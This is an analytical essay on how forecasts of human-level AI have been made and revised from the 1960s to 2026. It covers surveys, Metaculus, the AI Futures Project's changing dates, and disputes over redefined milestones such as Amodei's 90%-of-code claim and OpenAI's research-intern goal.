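He also found only three individual predictions in the collection from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. So experts did not keep promising AI in twenty years throughout the field's history. After about 1973, few of them discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's knowledge of one narrow subject.

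The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reports. Only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer than 50. If the middle group's answers were spread evenly, the median was about 40 years. Even at the end of what Muehlhauser considers the peak of AI hype, the typical researcher expected to wait about twice as long as the 20 years in the joke.

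### The famous early predictions

Critics usually illustrate the pattern of receding dates with a few quotations from the field's founders. Muehlhauser tracked down the originals and concluded that people often exaggerate the hype in them.

Herbert Simon, one of those founders, predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do." (Writers often date this to 1965, when he included it in a book.) Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in several areas, such as work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service. I think this reading is too generous, because comparative advantage is about which jobs are worth giving to machines, and people could have it even if machines did everything better. Read literally, Simon wrongly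 predicted that machines would be technically able to do all human work by 1980.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines. That was also wrong. But he may not have made his most quoted prediction. In 1970 Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald." Armstrong and Sotala cite the article in their introduction as an example of someone predicting that AI was imminent.

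Some of AI's founders grew more cautious over time. According to Moravec, John McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was saying it would take conceptual breakthroughs and "five to 500 years." Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by 2038.

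Good's forecasts are the clearest case of one person's date moving away. In 1962 he guessed that machines would transform science in 1978, 16 years ahead. In 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, so the wait had grown to 24 years. The formula for an uncertain yearly chance, b/(b + t), gives exactly this change: someone who starts with a median wait of 16 years and sees nothing for eight should then have a median wait of 24 more. The postponement was therefore a sensible size, though a critic could call it an evasion. Good probably didn't work it out this way, and the later date was still wrong.

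### Dates within a lifetime

Another explanation for the dates people choose is that they hope to live to see the technology. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues wanted to escape death by copying their minds into computers, and that they expected this to become possible shortly before they were likely to die. For a talk in 1993, she plotted the dates that people had publicly predicted against the years in which they would turn seventy. Rodney Brooks later wrote in a book that the two matched for each person. Maes didn't keep the data.

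In 2007, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made this into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. Kelly defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true within the lifetime of the person who made it. His law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology" fall on or before that date.

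Maes had found that predicted dates bunched at the end of the predictors' lives. Kelly's law makes the weaker claim that most dates fall somewhere within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly tested this on all the predictions he could find of the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine. About half fell within the predictor's lifetime, even though he generously assumed that everyone would live to 100, so his own data barely support the law.

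The strong version, that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives, fails badly for human-level AI. If it were true, someone ten years older would predict a wait about ten years shorter, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the correlation in the MIRI data as −0.017, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions and found that only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. A smaller count in Armstrong's blog post gave 6 of 37.

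The weak version is hard to test because the habit of predicting AI in twenty years would produce the same pattern. Anyone under about sixty who expects AI in twenty years expects it within their lifetime, whether or not they hope it will save them from death. Minsky said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime." He died in 2016, before that happened, but youthful optimism about his field explains the remark as well as fear of death does.

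Wishful thinking may still affect other predictions. AI Impacts points out that human-level AI wouldn't directly save anyone from death, while copying minds into computers might, so Maes could have been right about her colleagues. The group also suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for humanity expect it sooner. Kokotajlo wouldn't fit that pattern well, since he is among those who expect AGI soonest and his scenario includes an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone.

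### Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028

Some forecasters have kept the same date for many years. Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since the 1990s. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Shane Legg repeated his 2011 forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

Keeping a date is not necessarily better than moving it, though. Legg's median in 2011 was 17 years away. If he had thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hadn't arrived yet, 12 years without it should have moved his median to 2040, or to 2052 if he had been unsure of the yearly chance. To keep 2028, he needed either good news about AI in the meantime or a forecast that put very little probability on the years before the 2020s.

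Both are plausible. AI had improved enormously by 2023, and many people who make such forecasts think human-level AI has to wait for fast enough computers. Kurzweil's argument relies heavily on Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper and faster chips. On this view, the absence of human-level AI in 2005 or 2015 was no surprise and hardly counted against his date. But this also means that almost nothing could have refuted his forecast for thirty years, and nearly all the risk of refutation comes now. If AI falls far short of people in 2030, he can't say he expected it to take longer.

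He has predicted more than one milestone for the date, however. Armstrong and Sotala quote his prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly claimed that AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do." The second claim is far more demanding, and a critic should judge his forecast by it.

### Dates that moved closer

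Since 2020, the dates in the best-known collective forecasts have mostly moved earlier. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023, having run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. The date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date hardly changed over the first six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

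Metaculus forecasts moved much further. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* opened in August 2020. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median was 50 years away that year. By February 2025 it was April 2030, and a year later it had moved later, to 2033. For Metaculus's question about a weaker kind of general AI, The Decoder, a technology news site, once reported a forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020.

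The table puts these forecasts next to two older surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013. The 1972 figure is the estimate given above.

| When people made the forecast | Who made it | Date with even odds | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | early 2010s | about 40 |
| 2012–2013 | Experts surveyed by Müller and Bostrom | 2040–2050 | 27–37 |
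| 2016 | AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2061 | 45 |
| 2020 | Metaculus | about 2070 | 50 |
| 2022 | AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2047 | 24 |
| February 2025 | Metaculus | April 2030 | 5 |
| February 2026 | Metaculus | 2033 | 7 |

None of these groups kept a constant horizon of about twenty years. Metaculus's horizon fell from 50 years to five, passing through the popular range of 16 to 25 years. The 2023 survey's horizon was within that range, but it had shortened to get there.

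This movement is informative because the passing of time alone doesn't make a median date earlier. A jump of 13 years in one year requires news that forecasters at least took to be strong. Sarma and colleagues add that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier, and they think agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. I doubt the methods are very independent, since the people behind all of them saw ChatGPT in the same months and read one another's forecasts.

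The size of the shifts is also uncertain. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the probability of AI by certain years and the other half for the years in which it would reach certain probabilities. The median forecast was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second. This gap is larger than the 13-year change between the surveys, but the change is probably real because both surveys averaged the two versions. In 2023 they also invited researchers from six conferences and journals instead of two, but found no notable effect on the answers.

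Dates for the early end of the forecast moved less consistently. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10% chance of AI outperforming people at every task by 2027, two years earlier than the date they gave in the 2022 survey. But Grace and colleagues note that the 10% dates had receded since 2016, even though the 50% dates had moved closer. This makes sense if the mid-2020s arrived without AGI while AI improved faster than most researchers had expected.

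Metaculus has a different problem, because anyone can join. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) warns that a group's forecast can change only because different people are forecasting. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI. If more of them joined after ChatGPT, that would explain part of the fall from 50 years to five. *A visualization* therefore follows named forecasters, whose dates mostly moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

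People outside that circle still give distant dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen by 2100, so the date by which it has even odds of happening is later, probably in the late 2050s.

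Different people answered different questions in 2023 and 2026, so the two results don't establish that the predicted date recedes by one year every year, even though both dates, 2047 and 2050, were 24 years away. The 2026 question also requires most of a panel to agree that AGI exists, which could take a while after it does. The panel may also underestimate how fast AI is progressing. The median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

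### Forecasts before 2015 and since 2020

Before 2015, readers had good reason to ignore published dates for human-level AI. Experts and amateurs both favored dates about twenty years away, their predictions differed by decades, and they had no feedback to correct them. But the twenty-year pattern comes mostly from different people who each made one prediction, so it is poor evidence that forecasters habitually moved their dates to protect a belief. It also doesn't show that human-level AI was far off, because forecasters' habit of saying "twenty years" isn't evidence of how close the technology was.

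Armstrong and Sotala's explanation was that a date 15 to 25 years away is safe for the predictor. That explanation doesn't fit short-timeline forecasts made since 2020, because a date two or five years away isn't safe. The AI Futures Project, for example, expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and its members will still be working in the field when people check the forecast.

Today's forecasters also get feedback that earlier ones lacked. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind," work that will succeed given enough effort and money, from "insight," which needs new ideas and is much harder to predict. Forecasters can now measure the grind, using data on computing power, spending and time horizons, and they learn within months whether a trend has continued.

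But measuring the grind helps only if AI can be reached without new insights. Armstrong and Sotala complained that people who extrapolated computing power to a date for AI often failed to show that no new insight was needed, and the same objection applies to anyone who extrapolates time horizons. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed insight, and thought its age hinted that nobody was about to solve it. Alpöge and Claude proved it fourteen years later, in November 2026, and the maintainers of Lean certified the proof. That makes it easier to believe that AI can supply some of the missing insights, but it also confirms that people are bad at predicting when insights will come.

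The old pattern could also return with a shorter horizon, if forecasters say "five years" in 2025 and are still saying it in 2030. Metaculus's median was five years away in February 2025 and seven years away a year later, so its horizon grew slightly. The dates given by AI company leaders did not recede over about the same period. 80,000 Hours reported that in January 2025 they were putting AGI two to five years away, or 2027 to 2030. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described leaders of the big laboratories as putting it one to four years away, which is the same range of dates. These are loose summaries of what several people said, and one year is a short test.

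## How forecasters revised their dates after setbacks

Company leaders mostly give their dates in passing, so it is hard to tell when one of them has changed their mind. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are much easier to follow. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published the median AGI forecasts it could find for both since 2018. Lifland compiled the list and added the reasons where he knew them. The table gives the main entries and how many years away each date was at the time. Where someone named only a year, the table uses the middle of that year, as Lifland does.

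| When they gave the date | Kokotajlo's median | Years away | Lifland's median | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 | | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 | | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 8 | 2060 | 39 |
| July 2022 | | | 2050 | 28 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 | | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 3.5 | 2038 | 14.5 |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 | 2032 | 7.5 |
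| February 2025 | 2028 | 3.5 | | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 | 2031 | 6 |
| July 2025 | | | 2033 | 8 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | 4.5 | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 4.5 | 2035 | 9.5 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 | January 2035 | 9 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | 3 | mid-2033 | 7 |

In the last row, the January dates move a year and a half earlier, roughly the shift Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April.

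Some of the older entries are rough. Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's 2070 date from the 30% chance by 2040 that Kokotajlo gave on Metaculus in 2018, and the 2050 date from the 40% chance by 2040 he gave in early 2020. The formula for an uncertain yearly chance, b/(b + t), gives medians of 2069 and 2050, so these estimates are reasonable. The November 2020 entry comes from a remark about a "point of no return," not AGI itself.

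Kokotajlo's horizon fell from 52 years to 2.5 over about six and a half years, doubled during 2025, and then fell again. If it had been constant, every row would have the same number of years.

### How they came to expect AGI soon

Neither man started out with short timelines. In 2021 Lifland thought there was about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, applying a rule of thumb that people interested in AI and AI safety are biased toward short timelines, or that the field attracts people who already have them.

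In July 2022 he moved to 2050, writing that he and the forecasting crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on MATH and MMLU, which test competition mathematics and general academic knowledge. By January 2024 he had moved to 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, though he suspects GPT-4 was part of the reason. He then moved to 2035, he thinks at least partly because of "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines." In December 2024 he moved to 2032, because AI had scored better than he expected on RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, and early versions of his own model gave earlier dates than he expected.

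Critics can check the test scores but not what Lifland learned from the people around him. Those people may have had good arguments, but his 2021 rule of thumb was meant to protect him from this influence, and he can't say which argument changed his mind.

Kokotajlo made his fastest large revision in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, when he moved his forecast from 2050 to 2030. The list includes no reason for the change. By the end of 2022, the year he joined OpenAI, his median was 2027, and he kept it there for two years as the time remaining fell from 4.5 years to 2.5.

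### Why the dates slipped in 2025

In a January 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, its host Wiblin (2026) tried to explain why opinion on AI timelines had swung so far during the previous year. In his account, short timelines spread widely through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the second half of the year, people moved their forecasts to later dates than they had given before the reasoning models. He wondered how much of this came from mood or confusion and how much from research results that nobody could have predicted.

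Kokotajlo's dates don't quite fit that story. He moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, when most people around him were moving their dates earlier. His main reason was an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. They estimated when AI would max out a research engineering benchmark, then added time for the parts of a real programmer's job that the benchmark leaves out. Kokotajlo added that he probably found the argument convincing because of events like the "pretraining slowdown." Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, and larger runs had started to bring disappointing gains.

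That reason later weakened. In the group's August 2026 update, member Brendan Halstead mentioned a rumored "pretraining overhang" (gains from pretraining that companies had not yet obtained) that might push progress above trend in 2026.

In August 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In November he said that things were going somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario and that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though." Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July, after the corrections to his model and the evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved it to 2035 in November, when he saw the first results from a new model the group was building.

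### The December 2025 model

The new model's forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than that of the model published with AI 2027. The two versions of the old model had medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder," a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder (AC) the group uses now.

Most of the difference came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research before it fully automates coding. As an invented example, suppose fully automating coding would take six years of research without AI's help. If AI raises the pace of research steadily from normal to three times normal as the work advances, the research takes about 3.3 years. If the pace reaches only 1.5 times normal, it takes about 4.9 years.

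In a model like this, the same bad news also tends to delay a late forecast more than an early one. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that computing power and research staff grow more slowly the further ahead the model looks, so a forecast that moves later also spreads out over more years. If progress ran at half speed after 2030, for instance, a shortfall equal to one year of today's progress would take one year to make up before then and two years afterward. This may be part of why Lifland's median moved 3.5 years between April 2025 and January 2026 and Kokotajlo's only about 2.5.

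Nine months without AGI can't explain shifts that large. They would move a median forecast nine months later if the yearly chance of AGI were constant, and a year and a half later under the formula for an uncertain chance. So at least a year of Kokotajlo's shift and two years of Lifland's must have come from evidence against their forecasts or from mistakes they had found in their own reasoning.

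Modeling mistakes seem to have changed Lifland's forecast more than news about AI did. AI kept improving throughout 2025, and he mainly cites corrections to one model and the results of another. The April model was therefore off by years for reasons unrelated to AI progress. His own median for the superhuman coder in April 2025 was 2030, later than either version of the model predicted, partly because he suspected the model had flaws he didn't know about. In August 2026 he wrote in the AI Futures Project's update that he was glad he had allowed for them.

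### Greenblatt, Patel and Karpathy

Greenblatt also moved his dates later in 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. In 2026 he moved them earlier again and explained what he had got wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* concerns large programming jobs whose results are easy to check. He had expected AI's time horizon on such jobs, at a 50% success rate, to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be around 20 times as long, and he thought well over 100 times was plausible. He concluded that AI was further along than he had believed and that progress would be faster that year.

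He also noted that on tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Together, his figures mean that the checkable jobs AI could handle were 40 to 60 times longer than the typical jobs it could handle. A critic could accept every number in his post and still think AGI is far off, because AI would have to take over the typical jobs.

Dwarkesh Patel and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's AI work, also became known in 2025 for expecting a longer wait. Patel wrote that summer that AI couldn't learn on the job the way people do, and gave even odds that it would by 2032. In October, Karpathy said on Patel's podcast that AGI was about a decade away. Neither had been predicting AGI within two or three years, so they are poor examples of people who gave up short timelines. Patel comes closer, since he said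 in December that the models of 2025 would once have convinced him that AI could automate half of all knowledge work.

### The reversal in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than they had expected. They cited METR's revised measurements and the results of newly tested models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. They also mentioned the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which had reached an annual rate of over $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after the tool's release.

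Kokotajlo cut the time horizon that AC requires from three years to one. That decision can't be checked, but it explains only part of the shift. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months if the time horizon doubles every four months, while his median moved by about a year and a half. Lifland's median moved by about as much, and the update doesn't report that he lowered the requirement. His main change was to cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. Most of the April revision therefore probably came from the measured trend.

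The group also gave some weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was coming soon. It argued that if nobody at these companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count a little in its favor. The logic is sound, but company staff have reasons to sound optimistic, so the group was right to give their views little weight.

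The August update described the dates as only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AC was now November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Halstead, giving a forecast for the first time, said January 2029. The group combined its time-horizon method with two new ones, and Lifland and colleagues preferred the one that starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2x and assumed that AC would need 20x. He also assumed that the part above 1 would double every five months. Growing that part from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028.

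The forecast date for AC depends heavily on the inputs. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Starting from a current uplift of 1.04x would push it back to the spring of 2030. Kokotajlo treated that value as roughly the lowest plausible one, based on a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downward.

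Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently," and became somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three himself. He says he guessed at them without doing the math in his head. According to a footnote, the authors may have leaned toward numbers that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own inputs for it.

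The August post also changed what the dates mean. The group admitted it had never made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Some of its members had assumed no slowdown, while its documents implied the opposite. From then on, every forecast would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Dates from before and after August are therefore not strictly comparable, and some of the recent shortening may reflect only the new assumption. The group could also use a slowdown to excuse a late arrival, though stating the assumption in advance at least limits it to that excuse.

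The largest revision came on November 10, when Lifland and colleagues all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given only even odds that SAR would arrive before 2029. In August, Lifland had put his median for AC, an easier milestone, at January 2030, so his date for SAR must have moved at least two years earlier in under three months.

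The group's main reason for revising its dates was a METR report on how fast Anthropic was progressing. The group used the report to estimate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group looked for the flaw in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

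They then kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up matched the new estimate, which gave a median SAR date of February 2027. This is a shaky basis for a date, because it discards nearly everything that was likely under the model and relies on the few remaining simulations to predict what comes next. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up they had estimated for May, the date moved later.

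They also used simpler methods. Extrapolating how quickly AI is gaining research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff had reported gave mid-2028. These results don't depend on the simulations, and most still fall in 2027, so the forecast has more support than the filtered model alone would give it.

### Whether the evidence moved them, and how far

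The revisions went in both directions, and much of the movement each way came from changes in the estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later when it lowered this estimate in 2025, and earlier when it raised the estimate in November 2026. Forecasters who take their own model seriously should revise this way, and the revisions are hard to reconcile with the charge that they only make excuses. The November post also reports the small probability that the project's own model had assigned to the surprise, which Tetlock's experts rarely did.

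But that surprise supported the conclusion the group was already known for, and the group revised its dates quickly. Lifland took nine months to postpone his date by 3.5 years in 2025 and under three months to bring it forward by two years or more in 2026. Evidence that had less than a 4% chance under a model should have a large effect, so the quick revision may be entirely reasonable. A fair comparison would need equally surprising evidence for later dates, and there was none in 2025.

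With hindsight, pushing dates back in 2025 also looks like a mistake. In October 2026 Todd concluded that over the previous 18 months almost everyone, himself included, had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. If the November forecast is about right, Kokotajlo's median was closer to the truth in January 2025, when he said 2027, than in January 2026, when he said December 2030. He may still have been right to revise it, since evidence can be misleading for a while.

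None of these forecasters gave up the view that AGI could well arrive soon. Even at his most cautious in 2025, Lifland gave a median of 2035. But he and Kokotajlo had both once expected AGI to take about 40 or 50 years, so they can change their broader views as well as their dates. The bad news of 2025 was also mild. Lifland and Kokotajlo had estimated that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, which would stretch a two-year story to about three years.

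In August, Kokotajlo described how he revises his forecasts. He writes a detailed scenario, waits, checks whether events are roughly on track, and then stretches or shrinks the rest of the scenario to match the pace so far. He estimated that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring AC in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The method ties his dates to measurements, which critics should welcome, but it adjusts only the scenario's timing. If progress ran at 10% of the predicted pace, a two-year scenario would take twenty years and still end in AGI.

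The method allows for events "veering off in a different direction entirely," in which case he would need a new story. But he judges for himself whether that has happened, and the August update gives no threshold. The update counts the scenario's mid-2026 passage about China as a miss, because the Chinese government had apparently not pooled its companies' AI projects as predicted, but it still describes things as "roughly on track."

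## When a milestone is redefined

It is harder to notice when a forecaster changes what is supposed to happen by a date than when they change the date itself. People who expect AGI soon have redefined milestones this way several times since early 2025, much as some skeptics have changed their tests. A few of these changes were improvements.

### Clarification and evasion

Choosing a definition after seeing the result makes a success much weaker evidence. Suppose a forecast has five reasonable readings, and each has a 60% chance of coming true on time if the forecaster's view of AI is right and 20% if it is wrong. If the forecaster commits to one reading and it comes true, the evidence favors their view by 3 to 1.

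Now suppose they wait until the date and then pick whichever reading came true. If the readings succeed or fail independently, at least one will come true 99% of the time if their view is right and 67% of the time if it is wrong. A success then favors their view by only about 1.5 to 1. In practice, readings of the same forecast tend to come true together, so picking one afterward weakens the evidence less than this, but still weakens it.

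When a forecaster redefines a milestone, it matters whether they did so before they could tell what the result would be, since someone who sees a miss coming can loosen the definition a month before the result. It also matters whether the change made success easier to claim. A forecaster who makes their own milestone harder may confuse readers but isn't rescuing a prediction.

The most important question is whether the forecaster still scores the old version. Someone who says "my prediction failed as I worded it, but a better version came true" has hidden nothing, even if the new version was easier to meet and came true late. Readers can count the miss and judge the new version for themselves.

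### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code." He said that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He didn't limit the prediction to any company, and both Fortune (2025) and The Information reported it as being about all code. The six months ended in September.

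That month Amodei said that "70, 80, 90%" of the code written at Anthropic was written by Claude. He complained that people thought he had been wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. He had a point about the engineers, since in March he had said that programmers would still have to make the design decisions. But the low end of his range was below 90%, and his figures covered only one company.

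In October Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* calls this "a bailey within a bailey," a reference to the debating trick of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged.

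In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt graded the prediction, charitably taking it to be about Anthropic alone. He believed that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged into its shared code, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Counting single-use scripts would bring the share closer to 90%, but he doubted that many people would read the prediction that way. He concluded that it had probably failed even on the charitable reading.

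Amodei's miss was not terrible. Greenblatt took his words to imply about a 65% chance of success within six months. He estimated that his own expectations had made the actual outcome a bit more than twice as probable as Amodei's had, an advantage of a little over one bit. He was more bothered that Amodei wouldn't admit the miss, and he worried that Anthropic would do the same if its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 failed.

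The narrower claim may have come true soon afterward. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that AI now wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code and that he hadn't written any himself for over two months, according to Fortune (2026). If so, Anthropic reached 90% a few months late, within the 9 to 15 months Greenblatt had guessed, and reached "essentially all" slightly before Amodei's March 2026 date. But Cherny made his claim in a post on X, and Greenblatt had rejected a similar claim by another Anthropic employee a few months earlier, asking the company to publish a measured figure and say what it counted.

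The broad version still counts as a failure. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions, listed it as missed in September 2026. By the tests above, Amodei's defense was an evasion, because once the deadline had arrived he narrowed the claim to one that was easier to meet, and he never counted the original as a miss. He was not necessarily lying. Greenblatt guessed that, in the September remark, Amodei had a vague sense of the figure and described it in a way that hyped it.

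The share of code written by AI was also a poor measure to begin with. Anthropic's staff estimated in late 2025, as Redwood Research noted, that Claude sped them up by 20–40%, even though AI probably already wrote most of the merged code. Greenblatt argued that easily generated AI code raises the share without raising useful output much. One reader objected that if Anthropic kept its standards for merged code, engineers should be at least four times as productive when AI writes 90% of it. Neither could settle the disagreement from the share alone.

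### The automated research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI was on track to build an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

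This is a fair description of what interns do, but OpenAI's announcement cites no earlier definition and bases its verdict on "our measurements." Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment.

OpenAI did publish figures that let readers argue with the grade. In the September post it reported that over half of the successful tasks in the range of four to eight human hours had needed at least one intervention by a person. In November it gave success rates without any intervention, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported:

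| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures don't isolate improvement in the models. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

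These numbers don't contradict the September announcement, because the definition allows for human direction and the November rates exclude it. But they show how much that direction matters. Suppose a three-day task consisted of three day-long pieces, and the agent had a 35% chance of finishing each without help. It would finish the whole task unaided about 4% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since an agent that manages one piece of a project is more likely to manage the next. The definition doesn't include a success rate. If "can carry out" means that the system sometimes succeeds with help, OpenAI easily met the goal. But the published figures don't establish the stricter reading, that a researcher can hand over a few days' work and usually get it back finished.

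The research intern milestone therefore poses a different problem from Amodei's prediction. OpenAI chose a short phrase in 2025 and explained it when it was ready to claim success, so there was no earlier definition to score the forecast against and, as far as its announcement shows, no switch to an easier one.

The next goal could be redefined too. According to The Decoder, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would "define what that means" when the automated researcher arrives in March 2028, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. In 2025 The Decoder described the goal as a fully autonomous researcher, but OpenAI's September 2026 post describes one that works "under human supervision." The difference may reflect caution about safety rather than a lower standard of ability, but a reader in 2028 will need to know which. OpenAI has more than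 a year to publish the project length, success rate and amount of human help it has in mind.

### The AGI clause

For years, the word "AGI" had a commercial meaning in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, which would lose rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Most of the wording below comes from *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), in which the developer and blogger Simon Willison pieced together how the two companies had described the clause over time.

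| When | What counted as AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | In OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Microsoft's license, which was for "pre-AGI technologies" |
| 2023 agreement, which the press reported in 2024 | Systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
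| October 2025 | Whatever an independent expert panel verified after OpenAI declared AGI | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
| April 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |

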